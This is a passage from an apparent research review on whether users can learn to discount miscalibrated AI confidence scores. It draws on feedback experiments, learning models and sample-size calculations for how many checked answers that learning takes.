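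Busemeyer and colleagues distinguish function learning, in which people predict quantities, from category learning, in which people sort cues into a few groups. In one kind of category experiment, the same symptoms lead to disease A on 60% of trials and to disease B on the other 40%. Feedback on AI answers is similar because each answer is either right or wrong. But the accuracy a user has to estimate can change smoothly with the confidence score, as in function learning.

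The researchers built their model on the assumption that people use a single learning process for both. If they are right, the order of difficulty should be roughly the same for confidence scores. But their order comes only from function-learning experiments, and right-or-wrong outcomes could make the differences between shapes smaller or too noisy to detect.

The scores also cluster, whereas researchers in most of these experiments spread the cue values over the whole range. In Cacioli's comparison of 33 models, the median model gave 91% of its MMLU answers a score of 90 or more. Dai and Wang found similar clustering. Arkoudas and Batzoglou at first asked for any number between 0 and 1, but switched to five levels because the models used only a few values.

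When an assistant uses so few scores, the shape of its curve matters less. With only two scores, the curve can rise, fall or stay flat, but it can't change direction. With three, it could have a hump, but a user might memorise three rates instead of learning a curve, which would avoid much of the difficulty that people had with humps and waves in the experiments. But a user who hardly ever sees a score below 80 could fail to learn the lower part of even a straight curve.

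## Can people learn to correct miscalibrated AI confidence through practice?

People can learn to correct misleading confidence scores within fifty trials, at least when they are told immediately whether each answer was right and the scores separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The main evidence for this is the experiment by Li and Steyvers. Real confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones much less well, and in experiments closer to ordinary use, people have corrected them poorly or not at all.

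### Fifty trials with feedback

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each of their 200 participants to one of four versions of the AI. Participants earned a cent each time they correctly judged, from the confidence score alone, whether the AI was right. Every version of the AI was right half the time, so someone who always gave the same judgement would score about 50%.

The versions differed in the scores they attached to right and wrong answers. The table gives the median scores, before the display rounded them to the nearest 10%, and the participants' accuracy at the start and end of the session:

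| Version | Median score, right answers | Median score, wrong answers | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved a great deal with every version. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. By then, they also accepted 92% of its right answers.

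Much of what participants learned was that the scores were worth using, so some of this improvement had nothing to do with correcting a bias. With the standard AI, someone who read the scores literally and accepted only the answers scored above 50% would have been correct about 98% of the time from the first trial on. Participants were correct only 62% of the time at first, so they must have been making little use of the scores.

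But participants also corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence. Someone who took the AI's confidence literally would be right about 75% of the time with either version, while participants ended at 87% and 88%.

The reversed AI was the hardest to learn, as the older experiments on negative cues would suggest. Li and Steyvers counted participants as failing to learn if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or less. By that standard, 44% of people with the reversed AI failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

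The 44% is a rough figure. Each group had about 50 people if people were assigned evenly, and twenty trials are too few to classify anyone reliably. Someone who guessed on every trial would pass the 60% mark about 13% of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 70% would miss it about 23% of the time.

### How the learning model works

Li and Steyvers fitted their learning model to these judgements. In log-odds, perceived accuracy equals b + w × reported confidence, where b is general trust and w is sensitivity to confidence. After each trial, the prediction error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the perceived accuracy) changes both numbers:

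new b = b + α_b × error

new w = w + α_w × error × log-odds(reported confidence)

The learning rates α_b and α_w can each take one value after right answers and another after wrong ones. With the starting values of b and w, that makes six numbers to estimate for each participant.

Suppose a person using the overconfident AI starts with b = 0.62, the group's average, and w = 0.5, which is within the range that Li and Steyvers report. If the AI gives an answer a score of 70%, which is 0.85 in log-odds, the person's perceived accuracy is 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.04 in log-odds, or 74%.

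The answer is wrong, so the error is −0.74. After wrong answers, this group's learning rates averaged 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Trust therefore falls by 0.46 × 0.74 = 0.34, to 0.28, and sensitivity by only 0.05 × 0.74 × 0.85 = 0.03, to 0.47.

Next, the AI gives a right answer with a score of 90%. The person expected such an answer to be right 79% of the time, so the error is +0.21. The learning rates after right answers were 0.29 and 0.55, which raises b to 0.34 and w to 0.73. The two trials change the person's expectations as follows:

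| Score | Perceived accuracy at the start | After a wrong answer at 70% | After a right answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 47% | 43% |
| 70% | 74% | 66% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 79% | 87% |

The wrong answer lowered trust at every score, including 90%, where the AI had made no errors. The right answer then made the line steeper, raising expectations for high scores and lowering them for low ones. With more trials of both kinds, the person comes to trust high scores and distrust the rest.

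By trial 50, average trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while average trust in the underconfident AI rose from 0.57 to 2.5. Sensitivity rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 for the standard, overconfident and underconfident versions.

Participants who learned the reversed relation ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, while the non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners stopped treating high scores as a good sign but did not start treating them as a bad one. The two groups had similar learning rates for trust but very different ones for sensitivity. After wrong answers, the sensitivity rate was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners.

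Li and Steyvers conclude that people give most weight to the errors that are most informative about the AI. In the overconfident version, for example, trust changed more after wrong answers and sensitivity more after right ones. The design may explain part of that pattern, because wrong answers in that version had scores around 50%, where the log-odds are close to zero. The update to w multiplies the error by those log-odds, so wrong answers could hardly change w, whatever the learning rate.

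The model's predictions matched 75% of the participants' judgements. But participants only said whether an answer was "correct" or "wrong", not how likely it was to be right. The model treats each judgement as a random draw, so someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right should accept it 70% of the time. Many people would accept such an answer every time, and the model would then overestimate their certainty.

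### Why these scores were easy to learn

Li and Steyvers generated the scores from known distributions, so their AI's true calibration curves follow from the design. Let x be the log-odds of the reported confidence. Right and wrong answers are equally common, and within each group x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The log-odds that an answer with score x is right are then the logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves:

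log-odds(accuracy) = [(x − μ_wrong)² − (x − μ_right)²] / (2σ²)

Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the means of the two groups. The x² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line through the midpoint m of the two means:

log-odds(accuracy) = [(μ_right − μ_wrong) / σ²] × (x − m)

The means are 2 apart, so the slope is 2 / 0.5² = 8. For the overconfident AI the means are 2 and 0, and m is 1. A score of 70% has log-odds of 0.85, which gives 8 × (0.85 − 1) = −1.2, or an accuracy of 23%. Other scores work out as follows, in whole percentages:

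| Score before rounding | Standard | Overconfident | Underconfident | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 40% | 4% | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | 100% | 4% |
| 70% | 100% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 0% |

All four curves are close to step functions, and rounding the scores for display barely changes their shape. When the overconfident AI displays 70% confidence, its answers are right about 26% of the time, compared with about 95% when it displays 80%.

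Even the standard AI is far from calibrated, since the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 96% of the time. The experiment therefore had no calibrated version to compare the others with.

A participant with the overconfident AI only needed to accept answers the AI scored at 80% or more and reject the rest. This rule is right about 97% of the time, as good as the ideal observer that Li and Steyvers describe. Participants didn't have to learn how accurate the AI was at each confidence score.

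This AI was also overconfident at unusual scores. Its average confidence was about 69% and its accuracy 50%, but the excess was all at scores of about 70% and below. From 80% up, its answers were nearly always right. Language models tend to be overconfident at high scores instead. In Sánchez's audit, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong on about a fifth of the answers it scored 90 or more.

Only about 1.4% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers had a displayed score of 80% or more. Over 50 trials, roughly 70% of participants would never have seen such an answer. A user who checked 50 answers from the first invented assistant would see about seven such answers. The experiment therefore hardly tested how people respond to confident errors, which are the main problem with real scores.

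Real confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the scores in this experiment, which had an AUROC of almost 1. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2, and the average in Cacioli's comparison of 33 models was 0.70. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their scores followed similar bell curves, someone who used the scores perfectly would judge 80% of answers correctly at an AUROC of 0.88 and 64% at 0.70. Even people who had learned the correct rule would then often be told they were wrong.

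Learning was useful because the answers were evenly split between right and wrong. The first invented assistant is right at least 60% of the time at every score, so users who had to call each answer correct or wrong would do best by always saying "correct", whether or not they knew the curve. Knowing the curve would help them only with finer decisions, such as whether to check an answer that has a 75% chance of being right.

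Li and Steyvers mention other limits: the session lasted about nine minutes, feedback was immediate, and participants could not work out the answer for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people can move a cutoff and, with more difficulty, reverse one, but weak evidence that they can learn the gradual curves of real systems.

### When confident errors appear

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) exposed people to confident errors. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

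The control group used an AI that behaved the same way throughout. It was right 70% of the time, with confidence scores spread evenly from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this AI calibrated, but its curve is again close to a step. Every answer above 55% was right, every answer below 45% was wrong, and about two-thirds of those in between were right. Accepting every answer from 45% up and rejecting the rest would be correct 91% of the time. The control group was correct 89% of the time.

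A second group saw ten such answers and then five wrong ones with scores between 70% and 100%. The AI then returned to its earlier behaviour for the remaining 45 trials. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged correctly 78% of the time. Its earnings grew by 4.0 cents per trial after the errors, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group.

Five right answers with confidence scores between 10% and 40% did less harm than the confident errors. Earnings afterward grew by 4.2 cents per trial, and bets fell less.

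In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. The table splits the trials after the errors into an earlier and a later part:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to trial 40 | Average bet after trial 40 | Correct judgements up to trial 40 | Correct judgements after trial 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
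| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

After five or more errors, people's judgements improved again with practice, but their bets hardly recovered. They seem to have relearned which answers to accept but remained less willing to bet money on them.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the lasting caution as damage to trust. The caution was costly here because the AI made no more errors of that kind, but participants could not have known that. A system that has just given five wrong answers in a row with high confidence scores could easily do so again, so betting less is a sensible response.

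Participants also bet more cautiously on other types of question. When the AI made confident errors on only one of two types, trivia or mathematics, average bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. The screen labelled the type of every question, but participants only partly distinguished between the two. The students who learned two tasks side by side in Brehmer's experiment also treated them as more alike than they were.

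The five errors came in a block, whereas a real assistant's confident errors are scattered among many right answers. The results therefore apply more to a sudden change in an AI's behaviour than to a steady calibration curve.

### Correcting the confidence of human advisers

A study of human advisers used calibration curves more like those of real AI systems. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, Stanciu and Fiser (2022) had 60 people watch two fictitious advisers guess which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien and mark their confidence on a slider. Participants saw the right answer after each guess, and every 30 trials they saw each adviser's accuracy and average confidence.

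After 120 of these trials, the participants placed 60 bets of their own. They couldn't see the pictures, and the two advisers always disagreed, so they had to decide which one to follow. Each participant did this with two pairs of advisers.

In the pairs that mattered most, the two advisers were equally accurate, and their accuracy rose with confidence in roughly the same way. One was calibrated, and the other's stated confidence was about 15 points too high or too low. A participant who had learned this would correct the miscalibrated adviser's confidence by 15 points before comparing the two.

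Stanciu and Fiser estimated how much more confident the first adviser in a pair had to be before participants were equally likely to follow either one. A negative number means that they followed the first adviser even when that adviser was somewhat less confident:

| First adviser | Second adviser | Difference with full correction | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Identical to the first | 0 points | −0.1 points |
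| More accurate | Less accurate, equally confident | −15 points | −13 points |
| Calibrated | Underconfident | +15 points | −4 points |
| Calibrated | Overconfident | −15 points | −0.4 points |

Participants didn't correct for the overconfident adviser at all. They slightly favoured the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, when they should have done the reverse. When asked whom they would rather work with, 77% chose the calibrated adviser over the underconfident one, although both had been right equally often.

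The second row of the table shows that people could make a correction of about this size. When one adviser was right more often, participants gave that adviser's confidence a bonus of about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. But they may have just favoured the adviser with more right answers. In the last two rows, the advisers were right equally often, so participants would have had to compare each adviser's average confidence with that adviser's accuracy.

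This result is less encouraging than Li and Steyvers's, even though participants had more than twice as many trials with feedback. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Participants in this study only watched, apart from answering occasional attention checks, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants made a judgement on every trial. Participants in this study also had two advisers to follow and a slider without numbers. The advisers' accuracy rose gradually with confidence, so no single cutoff would be enough. No experiment has varied these features one at a time.

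Stanciu and Fiser are cautious about the overconfident case because individual participants varied widely around the average of zero. They also suggest that people might be more alert if an adviser had something to gain from seeming confident.

In an earlier experiment, people revised their own estimates after hearing an adviser. Feedback changed how credible participants rated the advisers, but an adviser's calibration did not affect how far participants moved their estimates. The advisers were either always right or always wrong, so participants had no reason to keep track of the advisers' confidence.

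### Little or no feedback

Users often don't find out whether an AI's answer was right. Researchers at the National University of Singapore studied this situation by asking 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, people were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They did this for ten practice photographs and then 30 more, all without feedback.

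Participants found it hard to tell that the AI was overconfident or underconfident and mostly assumed that its confidence scores were accurate. With the overconfident AI they switched to wrong answers more often, and with the underconfident AI they passed up more correct ones. Both improved participants' accuracy less than a calibrated AI did.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added support during the ten practice photographs. Participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. They learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end of the practice they saw the AI's overall accuracy. Most of them could then identify the AI's bias, but it didn't help them use its advice:

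| AI in the second experiment | Share of tasks where people switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 46% | 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | 45% | 7.0 points |

With the overconfident AI, support made people switch to wrong answers less often than in the first experiment. But they also left more of its right answers unused, 80% compared with 73%. Their gain in accuracy did not change significantly. Both percentages are high partly because they appear to include cases where people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

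Participants also lost trust in the AI's answers, though all three AIs were equally accurate. For the underconfident AI this was a mistake, because its answers were more accurate than its scores suggested. In the learning model, people needed to raise b, as participants did with Li and Steyvers's underconfident AI. Participants in the Singapore experiment learned that something was wrong with the scores but did not learn to adjust for it.

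Ten practice tasks gave participants little to learn from. A well-calibrated AI that is 80% confident should get eight of ten photographs right, and this one got seven. Without the written explanation, nobody could tell that one-photograph difference from bad luck.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, also found that people followed confidence labels. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label suited the answer, with the AI either confident and right or unsure and wrong, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 points. On the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

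Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of answer calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated AI gives some wrong answers with high confidence. The high and low labels matched whether the answer was correct in only 8 of 15 cases, so over the whole test they gave almost no information about correctness. The gap between 20 and 2 points mainly measures how far people followed the labels anyway.

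Participants rated the AI's advice slightly more useful when the label matched the answer (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that people sensed the mismatch without being told. The puzzles could also explain a difference this small, because everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order.

Confident wording can also lead users to rely too much on AI. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found a high risk of this in all five languages studied.

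### Effects on people's own confidence

Practice with an AI can change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that users' self-confidence moves toward the AI's confidence. This worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident.

An AI with cautious scores can have the opposite effect. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 beginners estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. Then they practised with an image classifier that displayed its prediction after each estimate. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI.

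The classifier was right about 94% of the time, and each group saw its output in a different form. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the predicted category.

Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The researchers describe calibration with a line in log-odds, as Li and Steyvers do, but their line converts a person's own estimate into the true rate. A slope of 1 is ideal, and lower values mean estimates are too extreme. This group's slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring a small general bias, an estimate of 90% corresponded to a true rate of about 65% at first and 77% at the end.

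These people had mostly learned to be less extreme in all their judgments. Their accuracy rose by about 4 points, much as it did in the other groups, and their ability to separate cancerous from healthy cells improved no more than the others' did. This general shift helps beginners who are right about 70% of the time, but it could harm experts whose high confidence is justified.

Outcome feedback did far less to improve calibration. All three groups' judgments were much too extreme during the 100 trials with feedback, and the two groups that then saw corrected probabilities or categories were about as poorly calibrated in the final test. The experiment didn't measure calibration before the feedback began, so it may have missed some early improvement. But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier studies in which outcome feedback failed to improve calibration.

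This is compatible with the success of Li and Steyvers' participants, who learned to interpret an on-screen number from which they could almost tell the answer. A beginner's own feeling of certainty is a much poorer guide to whether a cell is cancerous, so beginners learn less from each outcome about how far to trust that feeling.

Exaggerated confidence scores may even help people at first. In experiments described in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people answered either/or questions, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their answers. They did better when the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, which can help if people otherwise give good advice too little weight. But as Dhuliawala and colleagues point out, those experiments did not examine how the effect of miscalibration changes over time. With enough feedback,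 users might learn to discount the exaggerated scores, and the benefit would then disappear.

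## How many checked answers does a user need, and does being told the curve help?

A user has to check about 53 answers marked 95% to find out that only 85% of such answers are right. The user needs about 900 checked answers at each of two neighbouring scores to find out that accuracy is 80% at one and 85% at the next. A diligent user may therefore learn fairly soon how much to discount the scores overall, but will hardly ever learn how much accuracy changes from one score to the next.

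### Testing a single score

Both figures come from the calculation that researchers use to plan the size of an experiment. Suppose the stated confidence is p₀ and the true accuracy is p₁. The user checks n answers with the same score and counts the errors. If the score is accurate, the user should wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time (a two-sided test). If it is off by p₀ − p₁, the user should notice 80% of the time. The number of answers is then

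n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. For 95% and 85%, the formula gives (0.427 + 0.300)² / 0.01, or 53 checked answers.

The formula approximates the number of errors with a bell curve. The approximation is rough here because 95% accuracy produces only two or three errors in 53 answers, but exact probabilities give almost the same result. The user rejects the score after six or more errors. An assistant that is right 95% of the time makes six or more in 4.8% of cases, and one that is right 85% of the time does so in 83%.

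Users can become suspicious much sooner. In 20 answers, an assistant with 85% accuracy has about a 60% chance of making three or more errors, compared with 8% for one with 95% accuracy. If extra checking takes little effort, three errors in 20 are reason enough to start.

The calculation assumes that the user remembers every outcome, judges the score only once, at the end, and sees answers whose errors are independent. Real errors often come in groups, for example when an assistant misreads a document and then answers five questions about it. If outcomes within each group of five have a correlation of 0.2, the user needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many answers, or about 95. The calculation also assumes that accuracy stays the same, although it often differs between tasks.

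### Comparing two scores

Comparing two scores takes more answers because both accuracies are uncertain. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p̄ is their average, the number needed at each score is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The size of the difference matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers:

| What the user wants to tell apart | Checked answers needed |
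|---|---|
| A stated 95% from a true 80% | 26 |
| A stated 95% from a true 85% | 53 |
| A stated 95% from a true 90% | 185 |
| 75% accuracy at one score from 85% at another | 250 at each score |
| 80% accuracy at one score from 85% at another | About 900 at each score |

When scores cluster, the user has to check more answers, because the rare scores take longer to turn up. The first invented assistant gives 60% of its answers scores in the 90s, so the user has to check about 88 answers to get 53 with scores in that range. Its answers with scores in the 80s are right 75% of the time, and those with scores in the 90s are right 85% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 800 checked answers, of which 160 have scores in the 80s and 480 have scores in the 90s. Its scores in the 50s are 5 points too low. Detecting that would take about 770 answers with scores in the 50s, and because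 only one answer in 20 has such a score, the user would have to check more than 15,000 in all.

A user could save some effort by fitting one straight line to all the scores instead of comparing them in pairs. To detect that accuracy rises with confidence at all, the number needed is roughly

N = 7.84 × a(1 − a) / (b² × s²)

Here a is the overall accuracy, b is the slope of the line, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose accuracy rises by one point for every point of confidence. If the scores are spread evenly from 50% to 100% and accuracy averages 75%, s is 14 points and about 70 answers are enough to detect the slope. If the scores are clustered, with half at 90% and half at 95%, and the accuracies are 80% and 85%, s is only 2.5 points and the user needs about 1,800 answers to detect the same slope, about 25 times as many.

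The first invented assistant falls between these cases, at nearly 200 checked answers. Its user would learn that high scores are too high before having good evidence that answers with high scores are more accurate than answers with low ones. Until then, the user's belief that accuracy rises with confidence would come from prior expectation rather than from the checked answers.

### Users who seldom learn the outcome

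These numbers count checked answers, and people check only some of what they read. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 verified some but not all answers, 39 never did, and 14 always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites two surveys that seem to conflict with this result. In one, fewer than a third of users verified AI content, and in the other, 66% of employees relied on it without checking. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they verify "sometimes".

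*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 checkable answers from AI assistants, and found that users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the replies. Even if every such reply had revealed whether the answer was right, a user would need about 185 answers at the same score to get 53 checks. Many would not have revealed it, since asking an assistant "Are you sure?" only produces more output from the same system. However, the conversation records don't include checks that people made elsewhere.

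People may also check least where confidence is highest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. When scores cluster at high confidence, most answers fall in that range. Polished output may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* reports that the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude had produced an artifact, such as a document or an app.

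### Checking only the doubtful answers

A user who checks only the answers they already doubt gets a biased sample. Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers 95%, and 85 are right. The user doubts 20 of them, including 10 of the 15 errors, and checks only those:

| | All answers | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85 | 10 | 75 |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 50% | 94% |

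The checks were well chosen, since they caught two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work. But a user who concludes from them that "95%" means 50% is far off. The stated 95% is almost exactly right for the answers that raised no doubt, which are the ones this user has to take on trust.

The size of the bias depends on how much more often the user checks wrong answers than right ones:

observed odds = true odds × (share of right answers checked / share of wrong answers checked)

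In the example, the true odds of a right answer are 85 to 15, or 5.7. The user checked 12% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, so the observed odds fell to about 1. If the ratio of those two percentages is the same at every confidence score, selective checking shifts the log-odds by a constant. It then distorts the user's general trust but not their sensitivity to confidence.

A milder version of this bias appeared in an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Participants who saw how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer reported searching the internet for 40% of its right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. If the AI had been right 85% of the time, 81% of the searched answers would have been right. Without an uncertainty display, the study found no significant difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. A useful display can therefore help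 people choose which answers to check but make those answers less representative of the AI's answers overall.

Unnoticed errors bias the estimate the other way. Suppose the same user accepts all 100 answers without checking, and only five of the 15 errors cause visible trouble. If the user counts the other 95 answers as correct, the assistant appears to be right 95% of the time, which matches its stated confidence.

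People don't necessarily treat such samples as representative. *Constructivist Coding* describes an experiment in which selective feedback did not impair people's decisions. Participants seemed to fill in the missing outcomes from what they knew about the task. Doing this could help or harm a user of AI. For example, someone who fills the gaps with the stated 95% will only confirm it. Checking a few answers at random, including ones that look fine, avoids both biases.

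### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

When people don't learn the outcomes, they tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them. People overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser over the agreeable one when they got feedback. Their preferences varied widely without it, and although they could still tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice to some extent, they leaned toward advisers that agreed with them.

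How often a user and an assistant agree is informative about the assistant's accuracy if the two make independent errors. Suppose a user is right on 70% of two-option questions. A 95%-accurate assistant agrees with that user 68% of the time, and an 85%-accurate one agrees 64% of the time. The 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 4-point difference in agreement, and detecting it takes nearly 1,100 answers instead of 53, even if the user knows their own accuracy.

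Agreement is much more informative on questions the user is sure of. If the user is right on 95% of them, the agreement rates are 90.5% and 81.5%, and about 100 answers are enough. People seem to use this shortcut. Lu and Yin's *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. But users need the assistant most on questions they are unsure of, where its accuracy may be quite different.

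### Being told the relation

Developers could spare users this sampling by telling them the curve. A developer who has marked several thousand test answers knows far more about common scores than any one user will learn. The older cue-learning experiments suggest that people can use such information, and that it often helps them more than seeing outcomes does.

In an experiment by Todd and Hammond (1965), 72 undergraduates estimated a number from three features of a drawing: the size of a circle, the position of a chord in it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group saw the right number after each estimate. Another got feedback that let them compare how heavily they relied on each feature with how well it predicted the number, and a third got both. According to Holzworth's summary, feedback about the features worked better than seeing the right number alone, and adding the right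 number to it brought no further improvement.

Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) later tested which part of this feedback helps in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. They had 133 undergraduates predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later the students repeated the task, some after receiving feedback and others without it. Those told how the cues related to wins did better than those given no feedback. Telling students about their own way of judging did not help, either alone or in addition to the information about the cues. For AI confidence, this favours telling users how often answers marked 95 are right over telling them how much they have been trusting those answers.

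Instruction can also remove much of the difficulty of falling relations. In a 1978 study, *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication*, people predicted an outcome from two negative cues. They did better the more they were told about the cues and about falling straight lines, and with thorough instruction they could use a negative rule immediately. Schmitt and Dudycha's students, who had only outcomes to learn from, had learned little or nothing about such cues. In the 1978 study, people with more mathematical training also did better, so some users may need more explanation than others.

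The direction of a relation may be the most useful thing to tell people. In earlier studies, extra feedback often failed to help, or even did harm, when the cues were categories rather than quantities. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) describes three experiments in which feedback did help in such tasks if it let people work out which way each cue pointed. Participants then seemed to combine the cues linearly, although the true relation was not linear. For AI confidence, this kind of feedback would mainly help with the rare falling curves and would not help users correct for bends.

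People may not learn a nonlinear relationship even when they are shown correct probabilities. Soyer and Hogarth (2015), in *Learning from experience in nonlinear environments*, asked people to estimate the chance of success in a competition, which required combining information in a nonlinear way. People who saw only outcomes did not learn. Those who saw the correct probability after each estimate improved modestly, and a group that also had a memory aid did substantially better. The task involved more than reading a single score, so it is only a rough guide to calibration curves. Still, the results suggest showing the observed accuracy next to each score rather than explaining the curve once and relying on users to remember it.

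### What happens when AI users get better numbers

Developers can also correct the scores before anyone sees them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this with 150 people who used rain forecasts to decide about an outdoor activity and 175 who decided on loans. Each participant saw 20 predictions and their outcomes. Recalibration cut the ECE from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people trusted the recalibrated model no more than the original, and their decisions followed its predictions about as closely.

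The sample-size calculation makes the result on trust unsurprising, since 20 outcomes at various scores are too few to reveal an average error of 6 to 9 points. Participants were also not told that the numbers were better, so they would have had to trust the improvement without evidence.

Nizri and colleagues had more success with a second correction, which they based on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky decisions. In this theory, people act as if a probability p were

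w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value in the study, people treat a displayed 95% like 86% and a displayed 85% like 73%. The correction therefore exaggerates high probabilities before displaying them. An exact inverse would display a calibrated 85% as 94%, while the paper's approximate formula gives about 98%. In both tasks, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely with recalibration plus this correction than with recalibration alone, but their stated trust did not change.

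The study showed closer agreement with the model but did not show that people made better decisions. The corrected display is also overconfident by the usual definition, so a user who takes 98% literally would be worse off than with a plain 85%.

A single accuracy figure is easier to communicate than a curve, but users can't tell from it which answers to check. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a model's stated accuracy, and the accuracy people then observed, affected trust more than the confidence attached to each prediction did.

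Describing the bias in words has worked less well. In the Singapore experiments, published as *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who knew the direction of their AI's bias relied on the AI too little. They had no corrected number for each score, whereas the successful 1978 instruction explained the rule in detail. That may explain the different results, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

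Users may also misunderstand what a confidence percentage refers to. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about confidence displays. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings. In a separate experiment, 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer. Indicators of confidence or sources had small effects on how people saw the chatbot. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, although users can learn little about a calibration curve from one answer.

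Users who knew the curve would still have to decide how far to trust themselves. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people adopted an AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. A corrected score can improve the choice between the two answers only if the user's own confidence is also a reasonable guide to accuracy.
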